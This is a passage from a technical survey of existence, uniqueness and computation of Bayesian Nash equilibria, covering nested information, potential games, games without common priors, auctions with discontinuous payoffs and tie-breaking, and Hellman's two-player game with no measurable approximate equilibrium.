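The density f is finite everywhere if r is strictly between −1 and 1. At r = 0.99, f is about 7 when both types are 0. The condition requires only that a density exists, however large it is, so r = 0.99 and r = 0.1 both satisfy it.

At r = 1 both players have the same type, and the test fails. Jacobovic and colleagues use the version in which every player's type lies between 0 and 1 and the prior is uniform on the diagonal where all types are equal. Two such types drawn independently would be equal with probability zero, but the prior makes them equal with probability one, so it has no density.

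The same failure can be less obvious, as when two firms have independent private costs but both observe the same oil price, modelled as a continuous number. Each firm's type includes the price, so the price components always match and the game fails the condition. Even a 1 percent chance that two players see exactly the same continuous value is enough to violate it. The game satisfies the condition if the modeller rounds the price to the nearest cent, or if each firm observes the price with its own independent normal error. But either change produces a different game, whose equilibria need not be close to those of the original.

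### Equilibria without a density

A game that fails the test may still have an equilibrium. For example, if two players know the same continuous value v and nothing else, they play a finite game of complete information at each v, and each of those games has an equilibrium by Nash's theorem. The modeller must then choose one for every v in a measurable way, meaning regularly enough for expected payoffs to be defined. Earlier work by Stinchcombe and White covers this case and the case where one of two players knows everything the other knows. But Robert Simon showed in 2003 that some games without a density have no equilibrium, so a modeller whose game fails the test needs another theorem to guarantee one.

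Jacobovic and colleagues extend the two-player result to any number of players. Information in their games is nested, meaning that the players can be ordered so that each knows the types of everyone further down. For example, a firm's managers know more about its finances than large investors do, and large investors know more than small ones. Every such game with finitely many actions and bounded payoffs has an exact Bayesian equilibrium. This holds for almost any type sets that occur in practice.

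Suppose that in the continuous contribution game, player 1 sees both costs and player 2 sees only their own. Player 2's cost is then part of both types, so the types have no joint density, but the theorem still applies because information is nested.

The proof first shows that an epsilon-equilibrium exists. A better-informed player knows what a less-informed player believes, so with n players the first n levels of the belief hierarchy determine the rest. A finite set can therefore approximate the hierarchies. The resulting finite game has an equilibrium by Harsanyi's theorem, which yields an epsilon-equilibrium of the original game.

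Letting epsilon go to zero is harder. The limit of a sequence of epsilon-equilibria may require the players to correlate their actions, as the alternating strategies did when both players had the same cost, and then it isn't a profile of separate strategies. The proof therefore builds the equilibrium one player at a time, starting with the least informed, and makes each player's strategy consistent with those already chosen. Every stage involves infinitely many such choices, and the proof keeps the result measurable by using a theorem by Jean-François Mertens that game theorists had previously applied to stochastic games.

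Nested information doesn't cover the two firms that see the same oil price, because neither firm knows the other's cost. But once the price is known, only the costs are uncertain, and they are independent, so the game at each price passes the test if the firms' payoffs are continuous. Jacobovic and colleagues cite earlier work by Levy that gives conditions for combining the equilibria of separate games like these into one equilibrium of the whole game.

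Other results restrict the payoffs and allow any information at all. Einy and Haimanko study games with a potential, a single function p that changes by the same amount as a player's payoff whenever that player alone changes action. Take two firms that choose quantities a₁ and a₂, sell at a price of α − β(a₁ + a₂) and have unit costs θ₁ and θ₂. This is a Cournot game, and its potential is

p = (α − θ₁)a₁ + (α − θ₂)a₂ − β(a₁² + a₂² + a₁a₂)

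Any pair of strategies that maximises the expected value of p is an equilibrium, because a profitable deviation would raise that value further. Einy and Haimanko prove that a maximum, and therefore a pure equilibrium, exists if the potential is continuous and concave in the actions and every action set is compact and convex. Concavity resolves the conflict between compactness and continuity, so the types don't need a density. The two firms therefore have an equilibrium even if both read the oil price.

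The contribution game also has a potential, equal to 1 if anyone contributes and 0 otherwise, minus the contributors' costs. But this theorem doesn't apply, because each player either contributes or doesn't, so the action sets aren't convex. Letting players choose probabilities of contributing makes the sets convex, but then the potential isn't concave.

### Beliefs without a common prior

The theorems so far all assume a common prior. Kojevnikov and Song (2025), in *Existence of Bayesian Equilibria in Incomplete Information Games Without Common Priors*, instead put a condition on the players' beliefs, which they call absolute continuity of beliefs. It requires a single distribution ν, under which the types and any unknown facts about payoffs are independent, such that no type of any player assigns positive probability to an event that has probability zero under ν. When the players have a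 common prior, this condition is essentially the same as Milgrom and Weber's.

Kojevnikov and Song again move the beliefs into the payoffs, this time by multiplying each type's payoff by the density of that type's belief relative to ν. In this surrogate game, all players can treat ν as their common prior, and each type ranks its actions as before. A Bayesian equilibrium of the original game exists if and only if some surrogate game has a Nash equilibrium.

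In their main example, two players have real numbers t₁ and t₂ as types and are both uncertain about a number s that affects payoffs. Player 1 believes that s and t₂ are jointly normal. In this belief, s has mean 0 and variance 1, t₂ has mean t₁ and variance σ₁² > 1, and their covariance is 1. Player 2 has the mirror-image belief about s and t₁, with variance σ₂². Write f(s, t₂ | t₁) and g(s, t₁ | t₂) for the two densities. With a common prior, there would be densities φ₁ and φ₂ for the players' own types such that

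f(s, t₂ | t₁) · φ₁(t₁) = g(s, t₁ | t₂) · φ₂(t₂)

because both sides would be the joint density of s, t₁ and t₂. Taking logarithms gives

log g − log f = log φ₁(t₁) − log φ₂(t₂)

The right side is a function of t₁ minus a function of t₂, so differentiating it once with respect to each type gives zero. Differentiating the left side the same way gives 1/(σ₂² − 1) − 1/(σ₁² − 1), so the two variances must be equal. If σ₁² = 2 and σ₂² = 3, the difference is −1/2, and no common prior exists.

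Equal variances aren't sufficient either. Player 1 expects a high s to come with t₂ above t₁, while player 2 expects a high s to come with t₁ above t₂, and no joint distribution can satisfy both expectations.

The beliefs still pass the new test whatever the variances. Each has an ordinary density, so it gives probability zero to any event that has probability zero when s, t₁ and t₂ are independent standard normals. The game therefore has an equilibrium if the action sets are compact and the payoffs are well behaved, even though no common prior could have produced the beliefs.

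The diagonal case, in which every type is certain that the other player has the same type, fails again because ν would have to give positive probability to each of uncountably many points, which no distribution can do.

Kojevnikov and Song also consider type spaces that an analyst uses only to describe players' belief hierarchies. Two type spaces can generate the same hierarchies but have different equilibria. If the analyst's game passes the test, the game in which players condition only on their hierarchies also has an equilibrium, and its equilibria correspond to some of those in the analyst's game.

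### Uniqueness and small errors in the prior

An existence theorem allows many equilibria, and the continuous contribution game has three. Su and Xu (2025), in *Existence and Uniqueness Theorem of Continuous and Monotone Bayesian Nash Equilibrium*, give a condition for exactly one. They assume that types and actions come from compact, convex sets, that the joint distribution of types has a density, and that payoffs are smooth. Two quantities then matter:

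- σᵢ is the curvature of player i's payoff in their own action. It is the slowest rate at which the marginal payoff falls as player i does more.
- τᵢⱼ is the largest effect that a unit change in player j's action can have on player i's marginal payoff.

The equilibrium is unique if, for every player i, the sum of τᵢⱼ over all rivals j is smaller than σᵢ. If two strategy profiles are at most a distance d apart, the profiles of best replies to them are at most αd apart, where α is the largest of the ratios Στᵢⱼ/σᵢ and is less than 1. A map that shrinks distances in this way is called a contraction. There cannot be two different equilibria, because best replies leave each equilibrium unchanged and so would not shrink the distance between them. Repeated best replies converge to the equilibrium from any starting point, which gives a way to compute it.

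Su and Xu illustrate the condition with three Cournot firms that sell at a price of α − β(a₁ + a₂ + a₃), where α is now the price at zero output. Firm i has costs θᵢaᵢ + caᵢ²/2, with c > 0. Its own curvature, 2β + c, exceeds its two rivals' combined effect, 2β, so the equilibrium is unique. A fourth firm raises the combined effect to 3β, so the condition then requires c > β. But an earlier result by Takashi Ui, which Su and Xu cite, shows that the four firms have a unique equilibrium even if c is smaller, so the contraction condition is sufficient but not necessary.

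The contribution game can't meet this condition. If the players choose probabilities of contributing, each player's payoff is linear in their own probability, so its curvature is zero.

The contraction also limits how much the equilibrium changes when the prior is slightly wrong, such as one estimated from data. Su and Xu bound the largest change in any type's equilibrium action by a constant times the largest error in any type's beliefs. They measure the error by the Kantorovich distance, which is how much probability one must move, and how far, to turn one distribution into the other. The constant contains the factor 1/(1 − α), where α is again the contraction ratio, so the bound becomes useless as α approaches 1. The bound also requires marginal payoffs to respond smoothly to rivals' types.

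In the second Cournot example, two firms have types between 0 and 1 with joint density 1 + ρ(2θ₁ − 1)(2θ₂ − 1), where ρ measures how strongly the types are related. An error in ρ changes each firm's calculated output by at most 3β/(2(5β + 3c)²) times the size of the error. With β = c = 1 and a price of 3 at zero output, independent types give outputs between about 0.46 and 0.79, depending on the firm's cost. An error of 0.5 in ρ changes any of these outputs by less than 0.012.

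The uniqueness and stability results both require bounded types, so they don't cover the normal distributions above. They also assume that each player's available actions are fixed in advance. *Generalized Bayesian Nash Equilibrium with Continuous Type and Action Spaces* (Tao and Xu, 2025) allows a player's type to limit which actions are feasible, as when a firm's costs limit the prices it can charge. The paper still obtains a unique continuous equilibrium under a monotonicity condition. It also shows by example that uniqueness can fail if rivals' actions also limit what is feasible, as when firms share a scarce resource.

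### Solving a discretised game

Most methods for computing equilibria require finitely many types, so analysts often discretise a continuous game by replacing the range of types with a grid. Huang and Zhu prove that as the grid becomes finer, some subsequence of the discretised games has equilibria that converge to an equilibrium of the original game. Their proof covers two players with finitely many actions, and assumes that payoffs and the joint density are continuous in the types and that every type has a positive marginal density. They note that the argument extends to more players.

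In the contribution game, put n equally likely costs at equal intervals up to 0.8, so that five costs would be 0.4, 0.5, 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8. Solve this game for its symmetric equilibrium, then apply the solution to the continuous game by rounding every cost up to the next point on the grid:

| Costs in the grid | Highest cost that contributes | Probability of contributing | Most any type could gain | Ex ante gain |
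|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| 50 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.01 | 0.0001 |
| 500 | 0.533 | 0.466 | 0.001 | 0.000001 |
| Continuous game | 0.5333… | 0.4666… | 0 | 0 |

With five costs, a player whose true cost is just above 0.5 stays out and gets 0.4, but could get almost 0.5 by contributing. Few types could gain by switching, and most of those would gain less than this player, so the average gain is only 0.01. An analyst who reports an epsilon should therefore state whether it applies to each type or to the average.

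The theorem doesn't specify how fine a grid needs to be, and Huang and Zhu cite examples in which a finite approximation gives misleading results. Their algorithm solves the discretised game, applies the solution to the continuous game, and calculates how much a player could gain ex ante by deviating there. If the gain exceeds the chosen epsilon, the algorithm refines the grid and repeats. Convergence along a subsequence also doesn't determine which equilibrium appears. In the contribution game, a solver could return the symmetric equilibrium with a grid of 50 costs and an asymmetric one with a grid of 500.

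Tao and Xu avoid a grid by restricting strategies to polynomials in the player's type. Under their conditions, the approximate equilibria converge as the polynomial degree increases.

### Which theorem to use

| Condition | Guarantee | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Finitely many players, types and actions | An equilibrium, possibly a random one | Harsanyi |
| Compact action sets, payoffs continuous in actions, absolutely continuous information | An equilibrium | Milgrom and Weber; Balder for type sets without a notion of distance |
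| Nested information, finitely many actions, bounded payoffs | An equilibrium, even without a density | Jacobovic and colleagues |
| Compact and convex action sets, a continuous and concave potential | A pure equilibrium under any information | Einy and Haimanko |
| Absolutely continuous beliefs, compact action sets, well-behaved payoffs | An equilibrium without a common prior | Kojevnikov and Song |
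| Smooth payoffs, compact and convex type and action sets, own curvature greater than rivals' combined effect | Exactly one equilibrium; with further smoothness, a bound on the effect of errors in the prior | Su and Xu |
| Finitely many actions, payoffs and density continuous in types, positive marginal densities | Equilibria of some sequence of discretised games converge to an equilibrium of the original | Huang and Zhu |

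## Auctions and other games whose payoffs jump

In a first-price auction, bidders submit sealed bids, and the highest bidder gets the object and pays their own bid. Suppose a bidder who values a painting at 0.6 bids 0.3, and the only rival also bids 0.3. A fair coin decides the tie, so the bidder expects to gain 0.15. A bid of 0.301 would win for certain and gain 0.299, while a bid of 0.299 would lose and gain nothing. Payoffs are therefore not continuous in the bids, so Milgrom and Weber's theorem doesn't cover this game.

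Jumps like this are common in economics. Reny (2020), in *Nash Equilibrium in Discontinuous Games*, mentions firms that lose their customers when their price rises just above a competitor's, firms that avoid a fixed cost only by producing nothing, and politicians who win when a small shift in position brings in the last votes they need. Payoffs in the contribution game would also jump if players could pay any amount but got nothing unless their total payment covered the price.

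### Two bidders with uniform values

Let two bidders have independent private values, each uniform between 0 and 1, and suppose both use the same increasing bid function β. A bidder with value v can imitate a bidder with any other value z by bidding β(z). This bid wins if the rival's value is below z, which has probability z, so the expected gain is

z · (v − β(z))

In equilibrium, the best choice must be z = v. Setting the derivative with respect to z equal to zero at that point gives

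v − β(v) − v · β′(v) = 0

The sum β(v) + v · β′(v) is the derivative of v · β(v), so v · β(v) has derivative v and must equal v²/2. Therefore β(v) = v/2, and each bidder bids half their value.

To check that no deviation pays, suppose the rival bids half their value. A bid b of at most 0.5 wins if the rival's value is below 2b, so the expected gain is

2b · (v − b) = v²/2 − 2(b − v/2)²

The squared term is what the bidder loses by bidding anything other than v/2. For a bidder with value 0.6:

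| Bid | Chance of winning | Gain from winning | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.10 |
| 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.16 |
| 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.18 |
| 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.16 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.10 |

A bid above 0.5 costs more than 0.5 and wins no more often.

The jump causes no problem here because each bid comes from only one value, so ties have probability zero. A bidder's expected payoff jumps only at a mass point, meaning a bid that a rival makes with positive probability.

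A different distribution of values can leave the auction without an equilibrium. *Equilibrium existence in games with ties* (Olszewski and Siegel, 2023) gives an example by Lebrun in which bidder 1's value is 0 and bidder 2's is uniform between 0 and 1. If bidder 1 bids 0, bidder 2 wants to make the smallest bid above 0, and there isn't one. If bidder 1 bids more than 0, bidder 1 would lose money by winning, so in equilibrium bidder 1 must always lose. But then bidder 2 would have to outbid bidder 1 even when that means paying more than the object is worth to bidder 2, so this can't be an equilibrium either.

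If bids must be in whole cents, this auction has an equilibrium. Bidder 1 bids 0, and bidder 2 bids one cent if their value is above two cents and 0 otherwise. As the bid increment shrinks, bidder 2's bids approach 0 and their chance of winning approaches 1. But in the limit both bid 0, and bidder 2 wins only half the time. The limit of the equilibria is therefore not an equilibrium, and an existence proof that uses ever finer grids has to show that this doesn't happen.

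### Strategies that rise with the type

Athey (2001), in *Single Crossing Properties and the Existence of Pure Strategy Equilibria in Games*, proved existence for a large class of games in which higher types choose higher actions. Her single-crossing condition supposes that every rival's strategy is nondecreasing, meaning that higher types never choose lower actions. Write U(a, t) for the expected payoff of type t from action a. For any two actions a′ > a and any two types t′ > t, the condition requires that

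if U(a′, t) ≥ U(a, t), then U(a′, t′) ≥ U(a, t′)

and that the same hold with strict inequalities. As the type rises, the advantage of the higher action may change from negative to positive but never back.

A first-price auction with independent private values satisfies the condition. If a bid b wins with probability W(b), then the advantage of a higher bid b′ over b is

v · [W(b′) − W(b)] − [b′ · W(b′) − b · W(b)]

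The higher bid wins at least as often as the lower one, so the first bracket is nonnegative and the advantage never falls as v rises. The continuous contribution game also satisfies the condition if we rank types from highest cost to lowest, because the advantage of contributing, 1 − c − q, rises as the cost falls.

With finitely many actions, a nondecreasing strategy is a step function, so a list of the types at which the action increases describes it completely. In the contribution game the list has one entry, the cutoff of 8/15. If bids in the uniform auction must be multiples of 0.25, the list has four entries, one for each step from 0 to 1. In a symmetric equilibrium of that auction, bidders with values below 1/3 bid 0 and all others bid 0.25. A bidder with a value of exactly 1/3 expects to gain 1/18 from either bid.

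With these lists, Kakutani's theorem applies again. If two lists of cutoffs are both best replies, single crossing ensures that any list between them is a best reply too, so the set of best replies is convex. Athey assumes that the types have a joint density, so it doesn't matter what the types exactly at a cutoff do. The theorem gives a pure equilibrium for every finite set of actions, even if types are correlated.

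To allow a continuum of actions, Athey takes equilibria on finer and finer grids. Helly's selection theorem gives a subsequence that converges, and if payoffs are continuous, the limit is an equilibrium. In an auction she must also show that two bidders don't end up with a mass point at the same bid b. If they did, then on a fine enough grid nearly all the types involved would bid within a small distance d of b. By bidding b + d instead, one of them would pay at most 2d more and beat nearly all the rival's types in this group. For small d the extra wins are worth more than the extra cost, so the bids on that grid were not an equilibrium.

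This argument works only if the bidder wants the extra wins. With private values, a bidder who bids below their value always wants them. With interdependent values, beating a rival also gives information about what the object is worth, so Athey needs the extra assumption that a bidder's expected gain from winning at a given price does not fall when they condition on having won with a higher bid.

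Athey's results cover first-price auctions whose bidders differ in value distributions, attitudes to risk and reserve prices, as long as values are private and either independent or affiliated. Affiliation is a strong form of positive correlation, in which a high value for one bidder makes high values for the others more likely. The results also cover some all-pay auctions, in which losers pay their bids too, and price competition between firms with private costs. They don't cover auctions with three or more dissimilar bidders whose values are interdependent and whose signals are affiliated. In *On the Existence of Pure Strategy Monotone Equilibria in Asymmetric First-Price Auctions*, Reny and Zamir (2004) proved that an equilibrium exists in that case when each signal is a single number. They found that single crossing can fail only at ties between winning bids or at bids that no rational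 bidder would make. They avoided such ties by using grids on which no two bidders share a serious bid.

A game that fails single crossing may have no pure equilibrium. Athey describes an example by Radner and Rosenthal in which two players each choose one of two actions, and player 2 pays player 1 a dollar if they match. The types are correlated but do not affect payoffs. If player 1's higher types choose the higher action, player 2's higher types prefer the lower one. The game has no pure equilibrium, but it does have a mixed one, in which both players toss a coin whatever their type.

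McAdams (2003), in *Isotone Equilibrium in Games of Incomplete Information*, extended Athey's approach to types and actions with several dimensions, such as separate bids for a first, second and third unit. The extension requires a second condition, quasi-supermodularity, which roughly means that if raising one part of an action is worthwhile, it remains worthwhile after the player raises another part. McAdams used the result to prove for the first time that a pure equilibrium exists in auctions where bidders want several units and all pay the same price per unit, when types are independent and values are not private.

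Athey and McAdams both put most of their effort into proving that the set of best replies is convex. Reny (2011), in *On the Existence of Monotone Pure-Strategy Equilibria in Bayesian Games*, showed that convexity is unnecessary. Any nondecreasing best reply can be combined with the largest one by following the first for types below some cutoff and the largest for types above it. The combined strategy is nondecreasing, and it is also a best reply because almost every type still takes an optimal action. Moving the cutoff from the top of the type range to the bottom gradually turns the first strategy into the largest one. The whole set of nondecreasing best replies can therefore shrink continuously to a single strategy, which is the only condition on the set's shape that a fixed-point theorem by Eilenberg and Montgomery requires.

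The new proof allows a type to be an entire function, such as a bidder's value for each possible quantity, and lets the modeller choose how to rank types. Whether the method works can depend on that choice. McAdams had found a multi-unit auction with risk-averse bidders that has no monotone equilibrium under the usual ranking, and Reny proved that the same auction has one under a different ranking.

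### Payoffs that rivals can't easily upset

Other existence theorems don't require strategies to rise with the type. They use an idea that Reny introduced in 1999 for games in general. A player can secure a payoff at a given strategy profile if some strategy gives them at least that much, or as close to it as they like, even when the others change their strategies slightly. In price competition, for example, a firm that shares the market with a rival at the same profitable price can charge slightly less and secure almost its current profit, even if the rival's price changes slightly.

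A game is payoff secure if every player can always secure almost their current payoff. Such a game has an equilibrium if its strategy sets are convex and compact, its payoffs satisfy an ordinary condition, and whenever one player's payoff jumps down at the limit of a sequence of profiles, another player's jumps up. Many games meet this last condition because a jump only transfers customers or votes from one player to another.

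First-price auctions can violate it. In an example from Reny's 2020 review, two bidders have independent values that are uniform between 1 and 3. Each bids 1 − 1/n when their value is at most 2, and 1 when it is higher, so a high-value bidder always beats a low-value one. Each bidder's expected payoff is 5/8 + 1/(8n). As n grows, the strategies approach always bidding 1. In that limit, a coin toss decides every sale, so the bidder with the lower value sometimes wins, and each bidder's expected payoff drops to 1/2.

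Reny's weaker condition, better-reply security, covers this case. It requires that whenever payoffs converge along a sequence of profiles whose limit is not an equilibrium, at least one player can secure more than their limiting payoff. In the example, each bidder's payoff approaches 5/8. A bidder who always bid 9/8 would get at least 6/7 × (2 − 9/8) = 3/4 as long as the rival bid less than 9/8 with probability at least 6/7.

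The proof assumes that no equilibrium exists and derives a contradiction. At every strategy profile, some player then has a better reply that still works when the others change their strategies slightly. Reny combines these replies into a map that must have a fixed point. At the fixed point, some player's strategy would be strictly better than itself, which is impossible. The theorem guarantees an equilibrium in a large class of first-price auctions, though players may randomize in it.

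In a Bayesian game, better-reply security is hard to check directly because it concerns whole strategies, each of which covers infinitely many types. Carbonell-Nicolau and McLean (2017), in *On the Existence of Nash Equilibrium in Bayesian Games*, give three conditions that a modeller can check on the payoffs and the prior:

- For any pure strategy and any small ε, the player has another strategy that does at most ε worse, whatever the types and the others' actions are, even if the others then change their actions slightly.
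- For any given types, the sum of all players' payoffs never jumps down at a limit of actions.
- Information is absolutely continuous.

These guarantee an equilibrium, possibly one in which players randomize. Carbonell-Nicolau and McLean apply the result to Cournot games in which a firm's costs jump, for example because it pays a fixed cost only if it produces something. They also apply it to auctions in which the object is worth the same to everyone, with almost any correlation between types. In such an auction, a tie affects who gets the object but not what it is worth, so the sum of payoffs doesn't jump. With private values, the sum can jump down, as in Reny's example, and the theorem then does not apply. *Existence of equilibria in discontinuous Bayesian games* (He and Yannelis, 2016) also gives easily checked conditions on the payoffs and prior, and applies them to an all-pay auction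 with general tie-breaking rules.

Olszewski and Siegel study games with independent types in which payoffs jump only when players choose the same action. Their condition, favorable tie-breaking, compares two sums. The first adds up what each tied player would get by breaking the tie alone, in whichever direction that player prefers. The second is an upper bound on the players' combined payoff if everyone's types and actions changed slightly. An equilibrium exists if the first sum is larger whenever ties that matter have positive probability.

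In an all-pay auction, suppose bidders with values 0.6 and 0.8 both bid 0.2. Each could win for certain by bidding slightly more, for a payoff of almost 0.4 or 0.6 respectively, so the first sum is almost 1. When they tie, both pay but only one gets the prize, so their payoffs add up to at most 0.8 − 0.4 = 0.4. The condition therefore holds. Olszewski and Siegel show that in a broad class of such contests, an equilibrium can fail to exist only if some bidder has a positive probability of not valuing the prize at all.

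In a first-price auction with private values, the comparison can fail. If bidders with values 0.9 and 0.6 tie at 0.7, the first wants to win and the second wants to lose, so both sums are 0.2. Proving that an equilibrium exists then requires another theorem, such as Athey's or Reny's. In 2023, Olszewski and Siegel still described the general case of first-price auctions with interdependent values and correlated signals as open.

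### When no ordinary tie-breaking rule works

If ties instead go to the bidder with the higher value, the auction in which bidder 1's value is 0 has an equilibrium in which both bid 0 and bidder 2 gets the object for free. This suggests treating the tie-breaking rule as part of the solution and looking for a rule and strategies that together form an equilibrium. Jackson, Simon and colleagues (2002), in *Communication and Equilibrium in Discontinuous Games of Incomplete Information*, showed that with incomplete information there may be no such combination if the rule doesn't depend on the players' types.

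In their example, two bidders in a first-price auction have independent types, each uniform between 0 and 1. The object is worth 5 + t₁ − 4t₂ to bidder 1 and 5 + t₂ − 4t₁ to bidder 2. The object's value to a bidder rises with the bidder's own type and falls four times as fast with the rival's, as when a licence is worth less to a firm with a strong competitor.

Suppose a coin flip decides ties and, as one would expect, higher types bid at least as much as lower ones. If bids rose steadily from the lowest one, a bidder with a type near 0 could bid slightly more and beat only rivals with types near 0. The object would then be worth almost 5, so the lowest bid would have to be close to 5 to make this unprofitable. But even if the higher type always won, the object would be worth only 5 + 2/3 − 4/3, or about 4.33, on average, so at least one bidder would lose money. Both bidders must therefore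 make the same lowest bid b with positive probability.

But different types can't all bid the same amount b in equilibrium either. Every type that bids b must be willing to win a tie at b, since it could bid less and lose. A slightly higher type values the object more, so it strictly prefers winning the tie to losing it. It can win every such tie by bidding a little above b, so it won't bid b.

The 2002 paper's claim that no tie-breaking rule that ignores types would work was too strong. Andreas Blume found an equilibrium when all ties go to bidder 1. Bidder 2 always bids 3.5, while bidder 1 bids 3.5 if its type is at least 0.5 and slightly less otherwise. Jackson, Simon and colleagues (2004), in *Supplement to Corrigendum to "Communication and Equilibrium in Discontinuous Games of Incomplete Information"*, accept the counterexample but note that the original claim holds for any rule that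 gives both tied bidders some chance of winning. They also modify the auction so that no rule that ignores types works. With a probability below 1/200, there are two objects, and every bidder whose bid exceeds a random number between 0 and 6 gets one free. Each increase in a bid then has some value, which rules out strategies like bidder 1's.

Jackson and colleagues restore existence by letting players send messages about their types, which the tie-breaking rule can use. The players must find it in their interest to report honestly. In the original auction, two messages are enough. Let both bidders bid 3.5 and report whether their type is above 0.5. A high report beats a low one, and a coin decides between equal reports. Bidder 1's expected gains are then:

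| Bidder 1's type | Reports low | Reports high | Bids just above 3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.175 | 0.025 | −0.3 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 0.8 | 0.325 | 0.475 | 0.3 |

A high report raises bidder 1's chance of winning by 1/2 against every rival. The object is worth 3 + t₁ on average across rivals, so at a bid of 3.5 bidder 1 wants the extra chance only if t₁ is above 0.5, and reports honestly. Raising the bid would also add wins against high types, but the object is then worth only 2 + t₁ on average, which is less than 3.5. A bid below 3.5 would always lose.

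Tie-breaking rules that depend on reported types are rarely necessary with private values. *Existence of Equilibrium in Auctions and Discontinuous Bayesian Games* (Jackson and Swinkels, 1999) also uses such rules, but shows that ties never occur in equilibrium in a large class of private-value auctions.

### What to check first

In an applied model, the modeller should first check whether the actions need to be continuous. Real bids and prices come in whole cents, and with finitely many actions there are no jumps, so an equilibrium exists whenever information is absolutely continuous. The modeller should then solve the game with two or three different sizes of the smallest step and, if the outcome changes noticeably, report that it depends on the step size.

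If the actions must be continuous, the next step is to work out what happens at a tie:

1. Look for a player who, with positive probability, has nothing to gain from winning, like the bidder with value 0. If there is one, try a rule that gives ties to the player who values winning more.
2. With private values, check single crossing by asking whether a higher type gains at least as much as a lower type from an increase in the chance of winning. If so, and types have a density, look for an increasing equilibrium.
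3. With a common value or an all-pay rule, use the conditions of Carbonell-Nicolau and McLean or of Olszewski and Siegel, and expect that the equilibrium may be random.
4. If a rival's type affects what winning is worth, calculate the value of the object conditional on winning the tie. If a range of types would strictly prefer to win it, they will not stay at that bid under a coin toss.

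## Games that have no equilibrium

The auctions without an equilibrium had discontinuous payoffs. But a game can lack an equilibrium even with two players, two actions each and bounded, continuous payoffs. In that case, the players' information causes the failure. There are infinitely many types, and each player's type narrows down the other's so much that the types have no joint density.

In 2003, Robert Simon published the first example of a game with no Bayesian Nash equilibrium. It has three players, and the failure depends on its common-knowledge components. A state is a full description of everyone's type and of every fact that affects payoffs. A common-knowledge component is the set built by starting from one state, adding every state that some player can't rule out there, and repeating this for each state added. That the true state is in this set is common knowledge, meaning that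 everyone knows it, knows that the others know it, and so on. In Simon's game each component is countable and has probability zero, so there are uncountably many of them.

Each component is itself a game and has an equilibrium. To be an equilibrium of the whole game, a strategy must combine one equilibrium from each component, and Simon proved that no measurable strategy can. *A Bayesian Game without ǫ-equilibria* (Simon and Tomkowicz, 2017) explains that a component with probability zero does not determine how its equilibria fit together with those of the other components. Private values do not guarantee that a measurable equilibrium exists, since every player in the 2003 game knows their own payoffs.

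### Why strategies must be measurable

Some sets of types are non-measurable, meaning they are too irregular to have a probability. If the types that choose a certain action form such a set, nobody can calculate an expected payoff against that strategy or write the strategy down explicitly. Hellman (2012), in *A Game with No Bayesian Approximate Equilibria*, therefore counts only measurable equilibria.

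Simon's game does have equilibria in non-measurable strategies. Each type considers only a few states possible, so its expected payoff doesn't require an average over all types and exists whatever the strategies are. But Hellman and Levy (2017), in *Bayesian games with a continuum of states*, point out that adding one player removes these equilibria. The new player doesn't affect anyone else's payoff, but has a payoff that depends on the others' average behaviour over all states, like someone who bets on how often they will choose a certain action. If the others' strategies aren't measurable, this average doesn't exist, so the new player has no best reply and the enlarged game has no equilibrium of any kind.

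### A game with two players and two actions

Simon's game still has measurable epsilon-equilibria for every epsilon above zero, but Hellman found a two-player game that has no measurable approximate equilibria. The version described here is from the 2012 draft.

A state consists of a stage and an infinite sequence of plus and minus signs. Chance draws the stage, which is 1 with probability 1/2, 2 with probability 1/4, 3 with probability 1/8 and so on, and then determines each sign by a fair coin toss. Every state has a next state, which is one stage higher and lacks the first sign, so (2; + − − …) leads to (3; − − …).

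The players are Odd and Even. At odd stages only Odd is active, meaning that Odd's payoff depends on what both players do while Even gets 0 regardless. At even stages only Even is active. Each type consists of three states that the player can't tell apart and considers equally likely. One is a state where the player is active, and the others are the two states that lead to it. For example:

| Type | States it can't tell apart | State where it is active |
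|---|---|---|
| A type of Even | (2; + − − …), (1; + + − − …), (1; − + − − …) | (2; + − − …) |
| A type of Odd | (3; − − …), (2; + − − …), (2; − − − …) | (3; − − …) |

The only exceptions are Odd's types at stage 1, which know the state exactly because no state leads to it.

In the state (2; + − − …), Even has the first of these types and Odd has the second. As in this state, the active type always faces the type that is active in the next state.

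Both players choose U or D. The active player's payoff depends on the first sign of the sequence:

| First sign | Active player's action | Other player chooses U | Other player chooses D |
|---|---|---|---|
| + | U | 1 | 0 |
| + | D | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| − | U | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| − | D | 1 | 0 |

A type assigns probability 1/3 to its active state, so its expected payoffs would be a third of these. Hellman's general construction triples all payoffs to cancel this factor, and so do the calculations below.

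The active player wants to match the other player's action if the first sign is plus, and to do the opposite if it is minus. A type's best reply therefore depends on what the next type does, which depends on what the type after that does, and so on without end, because the stage always rises.

An equilibrium is easy to build on a single component. If one type plays U, the signs determine what every other type in the component must play. If that type plays D instead, all the other actions are reversed too. Defining a strategy for the whole game requires choosing one of these two equilibria on each of uncountably many components.

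### Why no measurable strategy works

The proof that no measurable strategy can do this comes from Yehuda Levy's work on stochastic games. Friedenberg and Meier's *Online Appendix* (2015) writes it out for the version in Hellman's published article. For the draft's version, it runs as follows:

1. **Almost no type randomises.** A type is indifferent only if the next type chooses U with probability exactly 0.3 (when the first sign is plus) or exactly 0.7 (when it is minus). The type after a randomising type must therefore randomise too. Two types that differ only in their first sign have the same next type, so at most one of them can randomise. If a share r of the sequences at one stage belong to randomising types, the share at the next stage is therefore at least 2r. After enough stages it would exceed 1, unless r is zero.

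2. **Every sign matters.** Write U as +1 and D as −1. A type's action is then its first sign times the next type's action. Applying this repeatedly gives

   a(n; x₀, x₁, …) = x₀ · x₁ · … · x_K · a(n + K + 1; x_{K+1}, …)

   Changing any one sign, however far along the sequence, reverses the action.

3. **A measurable strategy can't depend on every sign in this way.** Swapping two signs doesn't change their product, so it doesn't change the action. By the Hewitt–Savage zero-one law, an event with this property in a sequence of independent coin tosses has probability 0 or 1. At each stage, then, either almost all types choose U or almost all choose D. But changing the first sign turns every U into D and every D into U without affecting any probabilities, so each action must have probability 1/2. This is a contradiction.

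Rules that depend on only finitely many signs can approximate any measurable strategy arbitrarily closely. In this game, a rule based on the first million signs is no better than a guess, because the next sign can reverse the answer.

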